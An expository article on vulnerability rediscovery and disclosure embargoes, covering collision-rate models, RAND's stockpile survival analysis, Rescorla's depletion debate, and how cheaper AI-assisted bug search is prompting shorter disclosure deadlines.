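# Bug Collisions and Disclosure Embargoes as Vulnerability Search Gets Cheap

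## What a bug collision is and what an embargo is for

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow. A bug collision, also called rediscovery or independent discovery, happens when two or more parties find the same vulnerability without learning of it from each other. Usually only the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the software, can repair the flaw, and the repair takes time. Finders and vendors therefore often agree to keep a reported flaw secret while the vendor works on a fix, a period called an embargo. An embargo gives less protection when a collision is more likely to happen before it ends.

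### The life of one vulnerability

Suppose that in 2019 a programmer adds a routine to a free library that opens image files. The routine reads the picture's size from the file without checking it. If that size is false, the library can write past the end of the memory it has reserved, and an attacker can craft a file that runs their own code on the machine that opens it. Thousands of programs include the library, and nobody notices the flaw for seven years.

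On March 2, 2026, a researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the maintainers. The maintainers reproduce it, identify the affected versions, write a fix and test that ordinary pictures still open. On April 10, a criminal group finds the same flaw and tells no one. The maintainers release the fixed version on May 5, and a small accounting firm installs it on June 16.

| Date | Event | Who knows of the flaw |
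|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A programmer writes the faulty routine | No one |
| March 2, 2026 | A researcher finds the flaw and reports it | The researcher and the maintainers |
| April 10 | A criminal group finds it | The researcher, the maintainers and, without their knowledge, the group |
| May 5 | The maintainers release a fix and an advisory | Anyone who reads the advisory or compares the two versions of the code |
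| June 16 | The accounting firm installs the fix | The same public, but the firm is now safe |

Until May 5 the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the vendor does not know of it or has not yet fixed it. The fix time is the 64 days from the report to the release. The firm's patch gap is the 42 days from the release to the installation. Patch gaps differ from user to user, because some machines update automatically overnight and others never update.

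Researchers have used other names for these intervals. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes a 2015 framework that lists nine dates in the life of a vulnerability. The framework's "time to patch" corresponds to fix time, and its "time of exposure" corresponds to the patch gap. Both intervals are hard to observe from outside. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of attacks, and the open records did not give the day the vendor received a report for any of them. The day a given organisation installed a fix is not public either.

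Before a patch is released, the only people who know about the flaw are the finder, the vendor, anyone they have told, and anyone who has found it independently. After release, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used products, reported that attackers do this routinely and soon work out the details even when the vendor and researcher withhold them. Based on her team's experience with AI models, Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) treats the time from patch to working attack as zero, which she calls a reasonable though imperfect model. Installation is much slower. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI systems can do in vulnerability research, cites a measurement showing that companies can need over half a year to install a client-software patch on 90% of their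 computers. Secrecy can therefore protect users during the fix time, but it does very little for them in the patch gap.

### What an embargo buys and what it costs

Embargoes are part of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publication follows on an agreed or announced date. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) contrasts this with two older practices. In direct disclosure, the finder and vendor dealt only with each other and might never tell public authorities or the maintainers of vulnerability databases. In full disclosure, the finder published at once, sometimes without warning the vendor. Coordinated disclosure often also involves an intermediary. One of the oldest, CERT/CC, has coordinated disclosures since 1988. Its handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, describes the aim as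 finding and fixing flaws and deploying the fixes with the least harm to society.

Project Zero uses "coordinated disclosure" only for arrangements in which the vendor alone sets the disclosure date. Google's researchers worked that way for more than a decade, and by Project Zero's account many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team responded by setting a disclosure deadline, a date on which the finder publishes whether or not a fix exists. The term is now usually used more broadly and includes reports with such a deadline.

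CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes an embargo as a courtesy that the reporter or coordinator extends to the vendor, unless they have signed a binding agreement. The Linux kernel security team cannot sign one because it is not a formal body. CERT/CC also regards an embargo as moot once there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw or once details are public. At that point, everyone involved should publish whatever advice they have, even if there is no fix.

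Keeping quiet gives the vendor time to write and test a fix without alerting attackers who have not found the flaw. There can be many such attackers. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. Once the flaws were public, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of as much as 100,000.

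The same 18 cases show how silence can harm users. Attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. The sample contains only flaws that were already being exploited, so it cannot show how common that situation is. In the invented example, the criminal group has 25 days, from April 10 to May 5, to attack people who do not know about the flaw. If the accounting firm had known, it could have blocked image attachments or moved its most sensitive machines off the network, but an embargo keeps users from learning that they need such measures.

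Secrecy can also hinder the people working on a fix. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page favors handling most bugs in the open, partly because a small closed group is more likely to miss valid uses of the code and has less means of testing, so its fix may be worse. But Project Zero has seen leaks and slower patches when vendors shared its reports with third parties under embargo. CERT/CC advises shorter embargoes when many vendors are involved because the chance of an embargo failing grows steeply with the number of parties.

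Project Zero argued in 2019 that publishing a flaw before a fix is ready does less harm than it seems. Its reports usually describe one flaw in the chain that a real attack would need, and an attacker who could supply the others could generally have managed without the report. That argument depends on how hard it is to turn a report into an attack. Silvanovich now says that AI has made attackers faster at both finding and exploiting flaws. Her team is shortening its deadlines, but in stages, partly because vendors objected that an immediate change would expose users to flaws still awaiting a fix.

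If only the finder and the vendor know about a flaw, delay does users almost no harm, and Project Zero concedes that the vendor could then fix it without urgency. Lbath and colleagues point out that coordinated disclosure as a whole assumes discovery is scarce, so that nobody else is likely to find a reported flaw before the fix is out. When that assumption is wrong, each extra day of embargo gives an attacker another day to work undisturbed. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, cautions in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since malicious actors may find the flaw themselves. It wrote the guidance with the National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

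A vendor seldom learns directly that the assumption has failed, but it may receive a second report. CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery* gives the usual inference that a flaw found by two people working separately is probably easy to find, and that others who have not reported it may also know of it. That is a reason to publish sooner. But the inference holds only if the reports are independent, and often they are not. Researchers talk to each other, and a remark about "interesting things" in a product can send several of them to the same code. Programmes that pay for reports can also tempt a finder to share a flaw with friends before reporting it, in the hope of a larger total payment. CERT/CC therefore asks vendors to check where a second report came from and then reconsider the embargo case by case.

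### Two decisions that turn on the collision rate

The collision rate is the share of known vulnerabilities that someone else finds within a stated period. It helps a finder who has reported a flaw decide how long to wait before publishing. The wait is temporary because the vendor is working on a fix, so the finder has to weigh the chance of a collision in the next few weeks against the harm of publishing early.

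Governments also use the collision rate when deciding whether to report a zero-day or keep it to break into others' systems. In the United States, intelligence agencies' finds go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that the decision depends partly on how likely another party is to rediscover the flaw and use it maliciously. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even a review conducted in good faith would seldom favor reporting a flaw. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied one private stockpile, saw arguments on both sides, as quoted in FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017). It said a low collision rate may support keeping a flaw, but the rate is never zero and the consequences for an unprotected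 population could be severe, so the best course may be to keep only the flaws one is confident nobody else will find.

Embargoing a flaw and stockpiling it differ mainly in how long the flaw is kept secret. If the collision rate were 10% a year, an invented figure, and the risk were the same every day, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within *t* days would be 1 − 0.9^(*t*/365). That is 2.6% over a 90-day embargo and 52% over seven years in a government's stockpile, with no vendor working on a fix. Someone could reasonably accept that rate for an embargo but not for a stockpile.

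### Three quantities that share one name

A quoted collision rate may mean the chance that anyone finds the flaw again, that a hostile party finds it, or that somebody then uses it in an attack. If a student had found the image flaw on April 10 and reported it, that would have been a collision but caused no harm. The criminal group's find counts towards the hostile rediscovery rate, which is the rate at which parties who would attack rather than report find a flaw that someone already knows of. But even the group might never use the flaw. Project Zero points out that capable attackers often have others to choose from.

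The data cover these quantities very unevenly. A vendor can count duplicate reports, but hostile finders don't report, and outsiders learn of them mainly by detecting an attack. RAND's best-known figure has been quoted with different meanings. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) put the yearly rediscovery rate for the stockpile it studied at 5.7%, which CERT/CC quotes as the share that others had "discovered and disclosed". The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma* describes the same number as the share discovered by foreign governments and other intruders. Those are nearly opposite groups, since intruders have strong reason not to disclose what they find. A measure of public rediscovery misses the finds that intruders keep secret and includes finds by people who meant no harm.

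Public records give a rough estimate of how often vulnerabilities are used in attacks. Of the 418,263 CVE records (the public entries that describe disclosed vulnerabilities) in the database that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined, 3,690, or 0.9%, had evidence of exploitation. This is a minimum, because undetected attacks leave no evidence. The figure also covers all published flaws, most of which attackers may never have looked at, so it is weak evidence of what a hostile party does with a zero-day it has worked to find.

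The risk of harm depends on all three quantities, each conditional on the one before. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone else finds 10% of flaws during their embargoes, that a quarter of these finders are hostile, and that half of the hostile finders attack before the fix is out. Attacks would then occur during about 1.25% of embargoes. With the same 10% collision rate but no hostile finders, there would be no attacks.

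Rediscovery rates are also hard to compare when they cover different periods. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, found that 12.57% of vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser were rediscovered within 60 days. RAND's 5.7% covers a year, which at a constant daily risk is equivalent to about 1% over 60 days. The Chrome rate is therefore some thirteen times as high, although the published percentages differ by a factor of only a little more than two. Part of the difference must come from what each group counted, since one studied a browser's bug reports and the other a private stockpile.

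That conversion is accurate only if the risk is constant. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, warned that the choice of interval can change the percentage considerably. If rediscoveries cluster soon after the first find, perhaps because many researchers have just gained access to a new tool, a yearly rate scaled down to 90 days will understate the risk during an embargo.

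AI systems reopened the question in 2026 by making search cheap enough for many people to run similar models over the same code. In a May message to fellow Linux developers, *Documentation*, Tarreau (2026) reported about one duplicate a day over the previous week. According to the Linux kernel documentation, reporters should now treat any bug they found with AI help as already public. In November Project Zero announced that it would shorten its deadline in steps, and the AI developer Anthropic cut its own from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

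## Models of how often two searchers find the same bug

### A constant rate of rediscovery

The simplest model of rediscovery keeps the daily risk constant, as in the earlier comparison of an embargo with a stockpile. If *r* is the yearly rate of rediscovery, the chance that someone else finds the bug within *t* years is

*P*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

RAND's figure of 5.7% a year for one private stockpile corresponds to *r* = 0.0587, because 1 − e^(−0.0587) = 0.057. A 90-day embargo lasts 0.247 years, so the chance of a collision in that time is 1 − e^(−0.0587 × 0.247), or 1.4%. Ablon and Bogart used the same exponential form to estimate how long exploits last.

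Rates add up when searchers work independently, so *r* would be ten times as high if ten times as many equally skilled people searched the same code.

| Rate of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.0587 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Ten times as high | 4.7% | 13.5% | 44% |
| A hundred times as high | 38% | 76% | 99.7% |

Only the 5.7% rate was measured. The rates 10 and 100 times as high are illustrations, and nobody has measured a rise of either size. A shorter embargo avoids more collisions at these higher rates. Cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 avoids less than one collision per hundred bugs at the lowest rate, about nine at the middle rate and 38 at the highest.

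A constant rate also implies that a second finder is as likely to report a bug on the ninetieth day of an embargo as on the first. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, tested this on reports for Firefox and for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Among bugs that were still unpatched, they estimated the chance that a second finder would report one on the *t*-th day after the first report. That chance fell roughly as *t*^(−0.7) in Chromium and *t*^(−0.6) in Firefox, so on Chromium's fitted curve the risk on the thirtieth day is about a tenth of the risk on the first. After the early drop, both curves have long tails. Atefi and colleagues infer that people find a limited pool of bugs quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

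Such bunching can cause a large error when a yearly figure is scaled down. Suppose 5.7% of bugs are easy, with an average wait of 30 days before someone else finds them, and nobody else ever finds the rest. The yearly rate is still 5.7%, but the 90-day rate is 5.4%, nearly four times what the constant-rate formula gives. RAND's stockpile shows no sign of bunching, since Herr and colleagues cite its rate for periods of up to 90 days as less than 1%. The browser reports do show it, so the formula is safer for some populations of bugs than for others.

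### Why a known bug is easier to find than the average one

A bug under embargo is more likely to be easy to find than a bug picked at random from the same program, because somebody has already found it.

Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that a searcher finds bug *i*, and let two searchers with the same chances work independently. The first finds bug *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and both find it with probability *p*ᵢ². Of the bugs the first searcher finds, the share that the second also finds is therefore

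*C* = mean(*p*²) / mean(*p*)

Suppose a program has 100 bugs, of which 50 are easy (*p* = 0.9) and 50 are hard (*p* = 0.1). The first searcher will find 50 bugs on average, 45 easy and 5 hard. The second searcher will find, on average, 40.5 of those 45 and 0.5 of those 5, or 41 of the 50. The collision chance is therefore 0.82, although a searcher's chance of finding a bug picked at random from all 100 is only 0.5.

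The same formula can be written as *C* = mean(*p*) + variance(*p*) / mean(*p*). Since a variance is never negative, the collision chance is at least the average chance of discovery, and the two are equal only when every bug is equally easy to find. The gap widens as the bugs differ more in how easy they are to find.

### Correlated and diverse search

So far both searchers have had the same chance of finding each bug. If the second searcher has different chances *q*ᵢ, the collision chance becomes mean(*pq*) / mean(*p*). In the 100-bug program, the second searcher finds 82% of the first's bugs if their strengths are the same, 50% if their strengths are unrelated, and 18% if the second is good at exactly what the first is bad at. The second searcher finds half the program's bugs in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from how well the two searchers' strengths match.

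Shared tools can raise the figure further. If two people run the same deterministic program with the same settings on the same code, they get identical lists of bugs, so every find is a collision. AI models usually produce somewhat different output on each run, but people who give the same model the same prompts and target will still tend to search the same places. How much the finds of different models overlap has to be measured by experiment.

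Searchers' finds were correlated long before AI. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) gave several reasons. Searchers use similar tools. The security-critical part of a product may be small, which leaves few places to look. When someone describes a new class of bug, others look for examples in popular products. A new kind of target can also attract many searchers at once, as when researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries between August and October 2004. And a newly released product has obvious bugs that many users may run into. A capable new AI model can combine several of these causes, since it gives many people the same tool at about the same time and may make a whole class of bugs findable.

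Searchers are less likely to find the same bug when they look for different kinds. Atefi and colleagues found that Google's own reports about Chromium most often concerned errors at the bounds of memory buffers, while outsiders most often reported the use of expired pointers. Attackers may differ from both groups. The Firefox component that exploited bugs most commonly affected was fairly rare in outsiders' reports, although the comparison included only 18 exploited bugs. Herr and colleagues suggest that such differences arise partly because an intelligence agency can combine several weak or awkward flaws into a working exploit, whereas a less capable group may have to wait for a flaw that gives access by itself. The rate at which friendly researchers duplicate each other's finds is therefore an uncertain guide to the rate at which attackers rediscover bugs.

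Correlation between searchers also affects the chance that a large group finds a bug. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of finding a given bug, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If all 100 run essentially the same search, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays near 1%. But if the first finder used that same search, the others will almost certainly find the bug too. Someone who finds a bug by an unusual method can therefore expect more time before someone else finds it than someone who used a popular model and an obvious prompt. This reasoning supports the Linux kernel's rule that reporters should treat bugs found with AI help as already public.

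### Whether finding bugs uses them up

In 2004, Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether finding and publishing vulnerabilities reduces attacks at all. He considered someone who has just found a bug and can either disclose it or say nothing. Disclosure comes with a fix, but many users install fixes slowly, so attackers do some amount of damage, *C*_pub. Silence costs nothing unless a hostile party finds the bug again. In that case users suffer secret attacks, *C*_priv, and then the public ones as well once the bug comes to light. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

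*p*_r (*C*_priv + *C*_pub) > *C*_pub

where *p*_r is the chance of rediscovery. If secret attacks did a quarter as much damage as public ones, an invented ratio, *p*_r would have to be above 80%. Rescorla assumed that every rediscoverer is hostile, which favors disclosure.

Rescorla estimated *p*_r by looking for depletion. If a release of a program contains a limited number of bugs and people keep removing them, new finds should become rarer as the release ages. He examined four operating systems and found no reliable decline in any of them. He also dated 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database by the release that introduced them. Of the four yearly groups he tested, only the bugs introduced in 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates depletion, gave a half-life of about 2.5 years. The data were also consistent with no depletion, in which case the supply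 of bugs is effectively endless and *p*_r is close to zero.

Under the constant-rate formula, this half-life means a 24% chance of discovery within a year and 6.6% within a 90-day embargo, several times RAND's rate. Rescorla argued that disclosure would hardly be worthwhile even at that rate, because future damage counts for less than damage today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more harm than discovery by a friendly researcher. At 12% a year, the threshold is 52%. He thought even a 10% difference unlikely, since attacks on any significant scale would soon reveal the bug.

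Thor Lancelot Simon, replying on a mailing list that June, objected that the argument requires no correlation between the bugs he finds and those others are likely to find, and said his experience strongly suggested there was one. Rescorla (2004) wrote in the thread *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that the extent of independent rediscovery was an open question that had received too little study.

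Simon objects to a step in Rescorla's mathematics that treats a bug's chance of discovery as an upper limit on its chance of rediscovery. This is right if every remaining bug is equally likely to be found next, as Rescorla assumed. But when some bugs are easier to find than others, the selection effect makes rediscovery more likely than discovery. In the 100-bug example, the chance of discovery is 0.5 and the chance of rediscovery is 0.82. Rescorla acknowledged that *p*_r = 0 was unrealistic and that people probably do find some obvious bugs repeatedly, while the large pool of other bugs hardly shrinks.

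Ozment objected that the database could be months off on when someone found a bug and was unreliable on which versions a bug affected. He instead used the source code's history to find when each of 39 vulnerabilities in version 2.2 of the operating system OpenBSD was introduced and when it was repaired. Two of the ten statistical models he tried fitted the monthly counts acceptably, giving estimates of about 4 and 11 bugs remaining after 30 months. He cautioned that models that assume no depletion might also fit. In a larger follow-up study, he and Stuart Schechter still found a decline, though it began later and was slower. OpenBSD was a favorable case, because its developers actively hunt for bugs. Ozment's evidence on rediscovery itself came from Microsoft security bulletins that credited more than one finder.

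Neither author could measure search effort. A steady flow of finds may mean that the supply of bugs is endless, or that a growing number of people are searching a shrinking pool. Rescorla's half-life therefore describes bugs under the search effort of 1997 to 2002, and a large increase in effort could shorten it.

### Sparse or plentiful

Ten years later the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, applied the question to government stockpiles. If vulnerabilities are sparse, every repair improves security, because it disarms anyone else who has found the same bug. If they are plentiful, which he thought seemed to be true, the bugs that the United States finds and those that China finds "will largely be different" (quoted in Lawfare), and fixing one does little to stop a criminal from finding the next. Disclosure is therefore valuable and stockpiling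 dangerous if vulnerabilities are sparse, whereas a stockpile is fairly safe if they are plentiful.

In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a keynote at the Black Hat security conference, Dan Geer (2014) took up Schneier's distinction. He observed that removing one bug from six is a real improvement, but removing one from six thousand has no detectable value. He proposed that the US government buy up the world's vulnerabilities, offering ten times any competing bid, and make them all public, a plan that can exhaust the supply only if it is limited.

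Bugs can be scarce in some software and plentiful in other software. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argued that bugs are sparse in products such as Chrome and OpenSSL, where people search hard and fix what they find, but that the world's code as a whole is enormous and gains new bugs faster than people remove them. On that view, no single collision rate applies to all software.

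The number of bugs only partly determines how often searchers collide. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs, of which 10 are easy to find (*p* = 0.9) and 990 are very hard to find (*p* = 0.001). A searcher finds only about 1% of them, but by the selection formula, a second searcher finds 81% of what the first one found. Collisions can therefore be common even when bugs are plentiful, which may also reconcile Schneier's 2014 view with his remark, which Atefi and colleagues quote, that when one person finds a vulnerability, another probably soon will or recently has.

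For the same reason, frequent collisions are poor evidence that few bugs remain. Schneier (2015), in *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?*, pointed to techniques Geer had proposed for estimating the total. A standard method, which ecologists use to count animals, multiplies the two searchers' totals and divides by the number of bugs both found. In the 1,000-bug program, each searcher finds about 10 bugs and they share about 8, so the estimate is about 12, which covers the easy bugs but misses nearly all the others.

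### Collisions as search gets cheaper

Cheaper search helps both attackers and defenders. Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch (2010) modeled bug hunting as an asymmetric race between competing parties. In a simple constant-rate version, where attackers find a given bug at rate *a* and defenders at rate *b*, attackers find it first with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If both become ten times faster, that probability does not change. But when defenders find the bug first, attackers then have a much better chance of finding it during the embargo, unless the vendor also fixes bugs ten times faster.

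The chance of a collision depends on how many bugs there are to find. If a program has 100,000 equally findable bugs and others find 100 of them during an embargo, the chance that they find the embargoed one is 0.1%. With a hundred such efforts working independently, the chance rises to just under 10%. If the program has only 1,000 bugs, the chance is 10% with one effort and close to 100% with a hundred. So if bugs are plentiful, collisions stay uncommon for a long time even as the number of finds rises sharply, provided that searchers spread out. But if they all use similar tools and go after the same easy bugs, collisions will be frequent and fixing those bugs will barely reduce the total.

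If bugs are sparse, collisions should rise sharply and then fall. In the earlier example of a program with 50 easy and 50 hard bugs, about 0.5 easy bugs and 40.5 hard ones remain if the vendor fixes everything that either searcher finds. In a second round, each searcher finds only 4.5 bugs, and the collision chance drops from 82% to 18%. It falls to 10% after another round of fixes. A simulation that Herr and colleagues cite produced a similar pattern, with 9% rediscovery in immature software and under 1% in hardened code, although its creators had published no formal account of their method. Low collision rates can therefore mean either that bugs are plentiful or that the easy ones are gone. The number of bugs found helps distinguish the two, because it should also fall if the easy bugs are gone.

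The developers of Firefox expect to exhaust its supply of vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reported fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, and stated that "the defects are finite". It also reported that an elite human researcher could have found each of the bugs. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favors defenders, provided that they can fix the bugs and get the fixes to users quickly.

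The number of bugs found does not show how many remain. A search of Firefox with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs, and a later search with the newer model found 271. The two searches may have differed in scope and effort, but the increase suggests that how easy a bug is to find depends on the tool. In the 100-bug program, a new model that finds each remaining hard bug with probability 0.9 would raise the chance of a collision from 10% back to 90%. Collision rates could rise after each major model release and fall as vendors fix the bugs it finds. A bug's age would then be little reassurance that it will stay hidden, because years without discovery, as with some of the old bugs now surfacing, are evidence only that it was hard to find with earlier tools.

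New code can also keep collisions happening. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a pool that gains bugs through new code and changed settings while searchers and rewrites remove them. If nobody adds bugs, the pool eventually empties. If new bugs keep arriving, faster search produces a one-time surge of finds, then a steady flow that depends on how quickly they arrive. The pool of hidden bugs is then smaller, but searchers and their rivals find each new one sooner. Adding five easy bugs before the second round of the 100-bug example raises that round's collision chance from 18% to 54%. Mozilla warns that heavier use of AI in writing software could make bugs more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

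## How long zero-days last in a private stockpile

Rescorla and his critics could study only published vulnerabilities, but a stockpile consists of flaws that its owner has kept secret. Ablon and Bogart of RAND obtained data on one such collection from a research group, which they code-named BUSBY. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The exploits date from 2002 to 2016 and attack the products of 64 vendors, most often Microsoft and Linux. RAND studied 207 of them, excluding 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

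### Which flaws were still secret

Three analysts went through the exploit code and its documentation to find each exploit's "birth date", when the group found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting. They then spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching the web and public databases for function names and other identifying details. They called a flaw dead if anyone had described it in public, even in a mailing-list post that treated it as an ordinary error, and alive if they found no trace of it.

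By March 2016, 79 of the 207 exploits were still alive. Thirteen of these were "immortal", because the vendor no longer updated the product and so would never fix the flaw. Another 83 were dead. Vendors had issued a patch or advisory for 69 of them, other people had mentioned six in public without an advisory, and BUSBY had disclosed eight itself. The other 45 fitted neither group. Programmers had removed 21 of these flaws from current versions while rewriting code, apparently without noticing them, and the analysts could not determine the status of the other 24.

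The often-quoted figure that 40% of the flaws became public over 14 years comes from the 83 dead exploits. Without the eight that BUSBY disclosed, the share is 36%. Both percentages count exploits rather than flaws. An exploit may need a chain of several flaws, and RAND counted it as dead once one of them was public.

### Estimating lives that have not ended

Averaging only the lifetimes of the dead flaws would give too low a figure, because it would leave out the flaws that lasted. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts each flaw for as long as anyone could observe it. A flaw that BUSBY found in early 2014 and that was still secret in March 2016 counts as having survived two years, but it provides no evidence about how many flaws survive a fifth year. Statisticians call such a record censored.

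Ablon and Bogart applied the method to 127 exploits that had a known birth date and were either still living or dead through someone else's disclosure. The first five years looked like this:

| Year after discovery | Secret at the start | Became public | Observation ended | Estimated share still secret at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 127 | 26 | 5 | 79% |
| Second | 96 | 10 | 7 | 71% |
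| Third | 79 | 8 | 9 | 63% |
| Fourth | 62 | 5 | 7 | 58% |
| Fifth | 50 | 6 | 10 | 50% |

The calculation counts a flaw as present for half of the year in which its observation ended. In the first year, there were 26 deaths among 124.5 flaws, a risk of 21%, so 79% survived. In the second, there were 10 deaths among 92.5 flaws, a risk of 11%, so 89% survived. Multiplying the two survival rates before rounding gives a two-year survival rate of 71%.

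RAND's more detailed curve, drawn from individual dates, shows that a quarter of the exploits die within 1.51 years, half die within 5.07 years, and a quarter last more than 9.53 years. The curve stops before it reaches zero because many exploits were still alive, so it isn't enough to calculate an average. To extend it, Ablon and Bogart fitted a constant death rate of 0.145 a year, which implies an average life of 1/0.145, or 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). Only three exploits were still under observation after nine years, so the long end of the curve is based on little data.

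The type of flaw, the platform, the kind of exploit and whether the source code was public made no statistically significant difference to how long a flaw lasted, though with so few deaths a real effect could have gone undetected. BUSBY had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and the seven of these that died lasted 1.4 years on average. But that is a very small group, and a seller may have offered the same flaw to others.

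The median time from discovering a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days. BUSBY finished 71% of its exploits within a month and needed more than 90 days for only 10%. A skilled group that rediscovered a flaw early in a 90-day embargo would therefore usually have had time to use it. RAND's interviewees estimated that finding a flaw took about a month on average. Ablon and Bogart estimated the labor cost of finding and exploiting one at roughly $30,000, not counting searches that found nothing.

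### What the 5.7% measures

At a constant death rate of 0.145 a year, 13.5% of flaws become public within a year. RAND's headline collision rate is less than half that, although it comes from the same collection, because Ablon and Bogart calculated it differently. They imagined an owner who checks the whole stockpile at regular intervals and discards any flaws that have become public. They calculated the percentage discarded at each check and took the median, which was 5.76% for yearly checks and 0.87% for checks every 90 days.

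The median for 30-day checks was zero because no flaws died in at least half of the months. The true monthly risk must have been higher, since there were 83 deaths. The 90-day median has the same problem to a lesser degree. Including immortal flaws, flaws that rewrites had removed and flaws of uncertain status in the stockpile also lowers the percentage.

The stockpile mixes new flaws with old ones, which is the larger problem for anyone setting an embargo. An embargo usually begins soon after someone finds a flaw, so the first row of the table is the closer match. It gives a risk of 21% in the first year, or 5.6% in 90 days if the risk is even through the year. The table suggests that rediscoveries in this stockpile bunched soon after the first find, since the risk in the first year was about twice that in the second or third, although the 0.87% figure seems to show that they did not. Ablon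 and Bogart also noticed the early deaths, but thought the evidence for a changing rate was weak.

The 21% may be too high, because the 127 exploits exclude those removed by code rewrites and those too sensitive to share, most of which had probably escaped public notice. RAND also introduced an error in the other direction by dating each death by publication, which can come months after the second find. If a researcher found one of BUSBY's flaws on day 20 and reported it under a 90-day embargo, the death would appear at about day 110. Collisions in the first 90 days are therefore the most likely to be dated too late. Even the 5.6% figure is well below the Harvard group's estimate from browser bug reports.

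### Finders who keep quiet

Ablon acknowledged in CyberScoop's *Zero-day study* that RAND's rediscovery rate leaves out flaws that rivals find and keep secret. Other discoveries also leave no public trace, because a vendor may fix a flaw without announcing it, and some researchers save their finds for hacking contests or think it bad form to publish them.

Ablon and Bogart could not get a rival's stockpile for comparison, so they used public finds instead. This assumes that public and private searchers behave somewhat alike, an assumption they call weak. Two secret stockpiles could overlap more than the public comparison suggests, because government teams may use similar methods and want similar targets, or less, because a team that already has a few ways into a product has little reason to look for more. Lawfare adds that American agencies and their rivals have different operational needs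 and may search very different software. One team told RAND that others found flaws it held less than once a year, but that team, too, would seldom have learned of a secret find.

BUSBY's methods may also have kept its collision rate low. Public bug hunters rely heavily on fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. Some private groups take pride in never using automated tools and read the code by hand, which tends to turn up different flaws. RAND advised exploit developers to look in the most complex parts of a program, which one researcher called "the most annoying". If the collision rate is low because public searchers avoid such code, it would rise once they had a cheap tool that could read it for them.

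All of this evidence comes from one group. Ablon told CyberScoop that the collection was "very similar to what a government might hold", and the group's background makes that plausible. But the report says its results apply only to similar collections, and 207 exploits are too few to show how rates differ between, say, browsers and industrial equipment.

### Lifespans with other starting points

Attackers' own zero-days seem to have much shorter lives. Attacks on the 18 vulnerabilities described earlier had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, with a median of eight months and a minimum of 19 days. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) identified these attacks by starting with published vulnerabilities in Windows software and collecting the malicious files that Symantec's anti-virus products had linked to them. They then looked for those files in a record of programs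 that Symantec's customers had downloaded since February 2008. A file that appeared before the vulnerability became public was evidence of a zero-day attack.

They describe these durations as lower bounds. Two of the 18 attacks first appear in the month the download records begin, so they may have started earlier. The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported, many because the malicious files changed from one victim to the next.

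Much of the gap between ten months and RAND's 6.9 years comes from which flaws each study included. Bilge and Dumitras could include a flaw only after it had become public. Of RAND's 63 dead exploits with known dates, 36 lasted less than two years, so counting only the 63 would have cut the median life from five years to under two. Bilge and Dumitras's attack record also starts at the first visible use of a flaw, which may come long after its discovery. But unlike RAND's data, it includes flaws that hostile groups held in secret.

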